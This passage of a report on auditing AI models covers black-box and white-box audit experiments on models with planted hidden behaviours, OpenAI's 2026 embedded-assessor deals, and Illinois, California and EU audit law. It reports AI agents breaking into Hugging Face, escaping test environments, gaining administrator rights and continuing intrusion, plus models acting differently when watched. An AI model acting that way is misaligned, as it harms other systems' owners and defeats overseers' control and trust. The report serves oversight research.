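| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The first four rows are black-box methods and the last is white-box. When the agent had to use the same three black-box techniques without a helper model, it did no better than with ordinary chat. The improvement therefore came largely from having the helper generate many varied prompts.

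On the group of models that was easiest to audit, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against admitting the behaviour, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. For example, sparse autoencoders pointed to programming competitions in a model that faked solutions to coding problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

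The black-box advantage came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, as the model in Anthropic's original experiment had. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against admitting their behaviour, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The black-box techniques also require more control over the model's input than a chat window gives, so an auditor with an ordinary account on the hiring assistant probably couldn't use them.

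In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools help auditors learn anything they couldn't learn by asking the model to explain itself. They trained 720 small models to use hidden rules to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict the rest. When a model gave truthful explanations, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

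They also derived a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve an auditor's accuracy. Let *I* be the information the tool provides about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's earlier answers and explanations and from the new question. The best possible accuracy can rise by at most √(*I*/2). If the model has already explained its rule truthfully and in full, *I* is zero and the tool can't improve accuracy.

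Researchers planted the behaviours in all the experiments so far, but *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that had arisen on their own. It asked AI agents to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter what a model did. Agents that could use one of three tools for reading activations, including the one that describes them in words, did no better than agents that only read the conversation. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might be more useful for complicated deception. But Anthropic uses such tools in the evaluations it reports in its system cards, and the paper concludes that evidence from the tools about what caused a behaviour is only suggestive.

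Query access can be almost enough to audit a small model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for a certain group of patients. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

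GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of them, and 60 per cent failed the test they had set in advance, although most of those were real irregularities too small to pass. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the models hardly improved its descriptions of them. But these models take only 25 inputs, so an auditor can explore their behaviour fairly thoroughly, which isn't possible with a language model that reads whole résumés.

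### The case that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are insufficient, in large part because a model has so many possible inputs. An auditor who can only query the model has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for failures more efficiently. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Google had argued the opposite when lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, saying that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than access to its source code.

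Goyal and colleagues provide evidence for both positions, because the value of access in their experiments depended on the question. They measured the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which is close to what an auditor of the hiring assistant would want to know. With a large enough analysis program, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor measuring it mainly needs more outputs.

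The result was the opposite when a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. Internal data made detection possible, though far from perfect.

The experiment scored auditors on how well they detected lies by language models, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. An auditor with the text of 3,000 replies scored 0.90 on average, while one with 100 replies and the activations from a single layer scored 0.92. An auditor with 3,000 replies and the activations from that layer scored 0.98. But when auditors with full access to the activations faced kinds of lie that their detector had not been trained on, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An audit could therefore be unreliable even if the developer grants generous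 access.

These results suggest that an auditor with today's white-box tools won't necessarily find more than one with good black-box tools. They don't refute Casper and colleagues' argument that deeper access allows more scrutiny, because an auditor with the weights can still use every black-box method and can also fine-tune the model or search for failures. But the auditor needs the time and skill to choose well among these methods, as the sandbagging audit showed.

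Casper and colleagues also conclude that readers can't interpret an audit properly unless they know what access the auditor had. The success rates in *AuditBench* show why this matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in the benchmark, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. With ordinary chat, the agent misses 64.5 per cent of such behaviours, so the chance that the model has one after a clean audit is (0.1 × 0.645) / (0.1 × 0.645 + 0.9), or 6.7 per cent. The best black-box tool would reduce it to 4.5 per cent. For the hardest group of models, where agents succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on average, it would be 8 per cent, so readers would learn very little from a clean audit.

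## OpenAI's outside assessors in 2026

In the experiments on hidden behaviours, the researchers decided what each auditor could see. An auditor of a real company has to negotiate for access, and the company usually has a say in what the auditor publishes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour, and in November it signed agreements for four organizations to examine its models from inside the company.

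### Testing before release

Until then, outsiders had mostly tested OpenAI's models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests since GPT-4. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as release candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that the US government's testing institute studied ChatGPT Agent before release and later found two security flaws in it. But these testers saw little of how OpenAI used its models internally. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment for the GPT-5.6 Sol system card of 9 July 2026. The assessment found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly working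 against people's intentions) than in the comparison models. That same week, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were among the agents attacking Hugging Face. Apollo's finding may still be correct, because it only compares the model with others, and OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for its own test.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, called in late July for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents of this kind, The Decoder reported. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August,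 for a total of six days. OpenAI published its own account of the breach on the same day as their report. The investigators hadn't seen it in advance and did not check its claims.

The investigators relied mainly on two sets of records from OpenAI. The first was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, in a way OpenAI had not intended. The second was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the full text of their reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times. They also couldn't query the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

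The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an attack worked, but not how many agents did not take part. After the investigators described the gaps in a draft, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

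They then tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the messages. Any auditor can use a check like this when a company chooses the evidence. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but it could have hidden an agent only by removing that agent from both.

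Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people couldn't have read them all in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search them and pick out passages to read. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make deception look more innocent than it was. Greenblatt later wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones).

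GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one. They could have avoided this problem by using another company's model, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor process its confidential transcripts. The investigators' broad account is probably more reliable than the individual anecdotes, some of which they could not verify by reading the transcripts closely.

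### What the investigators could not conclude

The agreement covered seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine similar behaviour in training since May or the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

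They also agreed not to assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would probably care most about those questions.

The cut-off date also left some doubt about the evidence. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages much, but the investigators had no transcripts from those last days, so they couldn't rule it out.

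OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could state whether anything important was missing, and they wrote that nothing was, apart from the cuts they had marked.

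In a second review, which overlapped with the first, METR and Redwood had no such right. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but worked under escort and on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from that summary. Readers therefore had less information for judging the second review than the first, even though its reviewers had deeper access to OpenAI's code.

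### Pledges, conditions and dismissals

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify that they do. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

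Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter with conditions for such work. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter's main demands were that evaluators have the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors, and be free to publish without fear of retaliation. The letter also called for several evaluators with different specialities at each company, and for direct access to the board, which could presumably delay a release if the findings were bad enough.

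In October, METR set out a more detailed proposal for assessing how badly a developer's AI agents might plausibly behave. It said outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones), including training code and the company's simulation tools. An assessor could then change a model's training or test conditions and see whether a suspicious behaviour disappeared, instead of only reading about it in old transcripts. METR's wording is also more precise than Altman's because it specifies what the employee works on, and employees' access depends on their jobs.

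CNBC (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI disputed their explanation and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

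These statements don't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator, especially if the company had not made clear what the evaluator was allowed to know. But the dismissals could hinder later audits even if OpenAI was right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Staff can tell an auditor which records to ask for, but they are less likely to do so if they think they might be fired for it.

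### The four November agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the work also supported its commitments under a voluntary White House accord on AI.

Apollo is to test four claims about models covertly subverting their developers' control: that training did not encourage it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.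 Goodfire, a company that makes tools for interpreting models' internals, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training.

The terms below come from OpenAI's announcement and the assessors' statements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Longer extracts appear in press reports and in the blogger thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

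| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material available | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, safety documents | Internal models and systems, for analysis of the models' internals |
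| Duration | Four months | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Follows training runs |
| Right to publish | Two public reports, including limits on the work | Findings, after redaction | Findings, but not results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
| What OpenAI may withhold | Material, for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons; confidential evidence in reports | Confidential information | Material it has not approved; confidential information | Confidential information |
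| Choice of interviewees | OpenAI selects, Apollo may suggest names | No interviews listed | OpenAI approves | No interviews listed |

Some of these terms are better than those of the monitoring review. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold material from Apollo just because it might be unfavourable. Apollo may also list the questions it couldn't assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers can tell whether it found no problems or was unable to check.

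A further restriction applies to what Apollo can publish from interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI ended a test early, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. One employee can be mistaken, which is a reasonable argument for the rule. But Apollo might not have access to the log it needs, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

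OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, and according to thezvi it also asked to analyse internal incidents. But within the one training run, METR sets its own priorities and can design its own searches and experiments. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring, though the two haven't settled the scope.

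### Objections to the terms

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor who could read them might learn that engineers had doubted a test result before anyone wrote the official summary. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Anyone with a serious complaint would therefore have to let the company know they were talking to an assessor, which few people are likely to do after the October dismissals.

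Korbak called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise, and thezvi agreed but welcomed the work itself and the choice of assessors. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's work comes closest to a strict audit because it tests stated claims. Goodfire's is closer to technical help, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

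OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and could seek official statements about things they had learned informally. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, a real risk when the same few organizations assess several competing developers.

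This risk justifies some of the limits better than others. Access to the company's entire Slack would expose unrelated secrets and employees' private remarks, so OpenAI has grounds to refuse it. OpenAI could still let assessors search the channels about the training run or test they are examining. Requiring approval for interviews does less to protect secrets, because the assessors are already bound by confidentiality and OpenAI can redact what they publish.

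Full employee-like access would not solve every problem either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also warned that auditors who share an office and social life with the staff may find it hard to criticize them. Models may also behave differently with embedded assessors. Transluce found in August that frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI company. The effect was small on average, but embedded assessors still have a reason to examine records of ordinary use as well as their own test conversations.

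By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen said this mischaracterized the "initial access" the company intended to give, and that he criticized Apollo for trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale judged the access offered insufficient to assess Apollo's four claims.

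If Meinke's description is accurate and the access stays that narrow, Nightingale is almost certainly right. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part encouraged subversion, but they can't show what models did during internal use. OpenAI may still provide more, since Chen called the access "initial" and Apollo's work has two stages. But in its original announcement, OpenAI promised test results and monitoring systems in the first stage. Outsiders learned of the disagreement less than three weeks after that announcement, perhaps partly because Apollo has the right to discuss the limits of its work.

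### What Anthropic and Google have arranged

Anthropic chose staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluators. They are to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC also reported that Anthropic was in talks with METR and other non-profits, which planned to fund their own trials of "elements" of embedded evaluation. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

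Google has worked on the different problem of stopping a company from learning an evaluator's questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, that MLCommons administers privately with reserve sets of questions. Three Google DeepMind employees wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Hiding the prompts guards against train-test overlap, but the evaluator still tests from outside and could not use the method to investigate one of Google's training runs.

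Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier exercise that went further in some respects. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved any non-public information in it. Because METR assessed whole companies rather than single models, it could consider risks from models that nobody outside the companies could use. It could also ask four competitors the same questions, whereas OpenAI's November agreements give each assessor a different scope and different material.

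### Who pays the assessors

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face breach, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators could not have analysed so much material without this access. OpenAI also had to raise their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and lift restrictions that were blocking questions about hacking. An assessor can therefore be financially independent of a company and still depend on it for the tools and access the work requires.

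METR can refuse fees because donors committed about $71 million over six months in 2026. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it assesses employ thousands. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, arguing that the work is urgent and no settled funding system exists. A paid evaluator may start sooner, but has a reason to avoid displeasing the client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor who published an unfavourable report would see business "dry up".

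Goodfire has another possible conflict of interest. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that it declined. A firm with such ties can still do good technical work, but readers would want to know about them before relying on its findings. OpenAI's protocols for the November assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

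METR disclosed that its investigators worried a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should eventually be funded by a common pool or by governments, which would remove the need to please a paying client. But a company that chooses its own assessors could still decline to invite back those whose last report it disliked.

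## Laws that require audits or inspections: Illinois, California and the EU

OpenAI could set the terms for its outside assessors because no law required it to give them access. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has begun to regulate the auditors. In the EU, a regulator can demand documents from developers and test their models.

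### Which developers Illinois covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) calls it the first US law to require yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), earlier laws in California and New York generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

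The audit requirement applies to a company that has trained a "frontier model" and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't need an audit.

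Models trained with less computing power than the threshold are exempt, however capable they are. Outsiders can't easily tell which models pass the threshold, because many developers keep secret how much computing power they used. From 1 January 2027, each large developer must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company missing from the list might have no frontier model, or it might have failed to file, for which the penalty is $1,000 a day.

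The Act is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a hiring assistant that unfairly rejects women.

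### Auditing a company against its own promises

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year and, with each new model, publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments.

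The auditor checks whether the company has complied with these duties. The Act lists the subjects of the framework but lets the company decide what to promise about each. Suppose one company promises that two outside groups will test every new model for four weeks before release, while another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If the first gives one group only three weeks, it has broken its promise and may have to pay a penalty. The second could skip outside testing and still pass its audit.

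The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company can also weaken a promise, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The public would then at least have a record of the change, and critics could ask why the company made it.

The auditor must write a report that describes any material departures from the requirements and the reasons for them, recommends any needed improvements, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also list the audit staff and their conflicts of interest, and explain the method and the kinds of information reviewed. These details would help readers notice if an audit was narrow.

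The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But the Act does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

### What the auditor can see and the public can read

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, much as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood reviewed its monitoring system.

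| Information | Hired auditor | Illinois officials | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model reports | Full versions | Published versions | Published versions, possibly redacted |
| Audit report | Writes it | Redacted version | Redacted version and a summary |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | If reasonably necessary | Summaries, normally every three months | No |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | If reasonably necessary | Within 72 hours | Anonymized yearly totals |
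| Auditor's working papers | Yes, within the company's security rules | Only if they happen to obtain them | No |

The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove information only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

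Nobody outside the company has a duty to check the redactions. The state attorney general could sue over an excessive redaction, but would have to start the case without seeing the hidden text. The Act also doesn't give the auditor an explicit right to tell readers whether the redactions removed anything important, a right METR had when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. An auditor could ask for that right in the contract.

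### What an Illinois audit could miss

An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework without learning whether the framework was adequate. If a company sets its danger threshold for biological weapons too high, a model can remain below it and still be dangerous. The auditor may recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but the Act does not require an opinion on whether the model is safe.

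The Act also doesn't make clear whether auditors can run their own tests. The right to "materials" plainly covers test logs and internal documents. It might not cover querying an unreleased model, fine-tuning it or interviewing the engineers who tested it, none of which the Act mentions. The experiments with hidden behaviours suggest that such access matters, because a model can have a fault that the company's own tests didn't reveal.

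Another weakness is that the duty to report incidents is in a different section of the Act from the duties the auditor checks, although the framework must explain how the company responds to incidents. The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face caused no injuries and less than $1 billion in damage, it would qualify only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

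The Act applies even to models that nobody outside the company can use. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the company has released it. The framework must also cover the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, which tests shortly before release can easily miss.

An auditor of the hiring assistant would gain very little. The developer would have to publish the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use, but companies mostly publish these already. The developer would not have to disclose the model's training data, its train-test overlap or which version of the model the API serves.

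### Penalties and start dates

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the main duties, including failing to have an audit and failing to follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. That fine might be less than a thorough audit costs, since METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models during a six-day investigation at about $400,000. Damage to a company's reputation would probably be a stronger deterrent, at least for companies that sell to cautious businesses.

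The framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028, except that the audit requirement begins 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that date is later. The Act gives no separate start date for reports on new models or for incident reporting, but Hunton says some provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. The Act also sets no deadline for an auditor to finish, so the public may not see an audit report until well into 2028 or later.

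### California's rules for auditors

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53 (2025), requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report some critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Outsiders therefore have claims to test, much as they do in Illinois, but the law doesn't require developers to give anyone access to test them.

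Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. They deal with who is fit to perform an audit and do not require developers to have one.

The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state has recognized as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest and whether they are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organization, for instance because of weak cybersecurity or false statements in an audit report. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

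A recognized organization must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding. Readers of the report could learn how the auditor works and who pays it, but the law doesn't require the auditor to publish what it found at any particular company.

SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that the system was audited under a recognized standard, though this is not conclusive. This could encourage useful audits, but a company preparing for lawsuits will also prefer an audit it expects to pass.

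The second law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may perform "covered" audits in California. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. The rule probably won't apply to academics who test a model on their own initiative, because SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who does this work on behalf of another party.

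AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a later investigator could find out what an auditor had known. This would be difficult if the company had forbidden the auditor to take copies.

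Mondaq also reports that Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order raises the possibility of placing recognized auditors inside frontier AI companies, which would go well beyond the two laws.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

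### What EU developers must document

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document far more about a model than they have to publish. They must publish a summary of the training data, but most of the other information goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model.

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation to provide to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation must describe the model's design and training process, how much computing power and energy the training used, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and the methods for detecting biases in the data. It covers much of what the transparency index found companies keeping secret, but an outside auditor has no right to read it.

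The developer must give a shorter set of documents to companies that intend to build the model into their own products. These cover the model's abilities and limits, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data, subject to protection for trade secrets. The small firm behind the hiring assistant could ask for these documents and, if its contract allowed, show them to its auditor. The firm would not be entitled to the developer's account of how it looked for bias, which the Act requires only in the documentation for regulators. Open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless they pose a "systemic risk".

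The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) and use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.

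The code's safety chapter commits developers to having qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model before release. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is sufficiently similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches early enough and can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are scarce, so this second exception could be important.

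After release, the developer is supposed to give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. An auditor with an ordinary account usually gets neither the reasoning nor that version. Under the code, the developer also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules on safety and reporting flaws, a protection similar to the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the full safety report goes to the AI Office, while the public may see only a summary.

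### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If this information is inadequate, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

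These powers differ from an Illinois audit in two useful ways. The Commission chooses the experts, who therefore don't depend on the developer for their next contract. And a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks the same fines as one that fails to publish its training-data summary. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. But it doesn't have to carry out regular inspections, and outsiders have no general right to its evidence.

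By mid-October 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

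The AI Act may limit any investigation because it does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the tests in question are therefore outside the law. If they are right, the Commission could struggle to obtain the records of some of the most serious known incidents, because the models had not yet reached customers.

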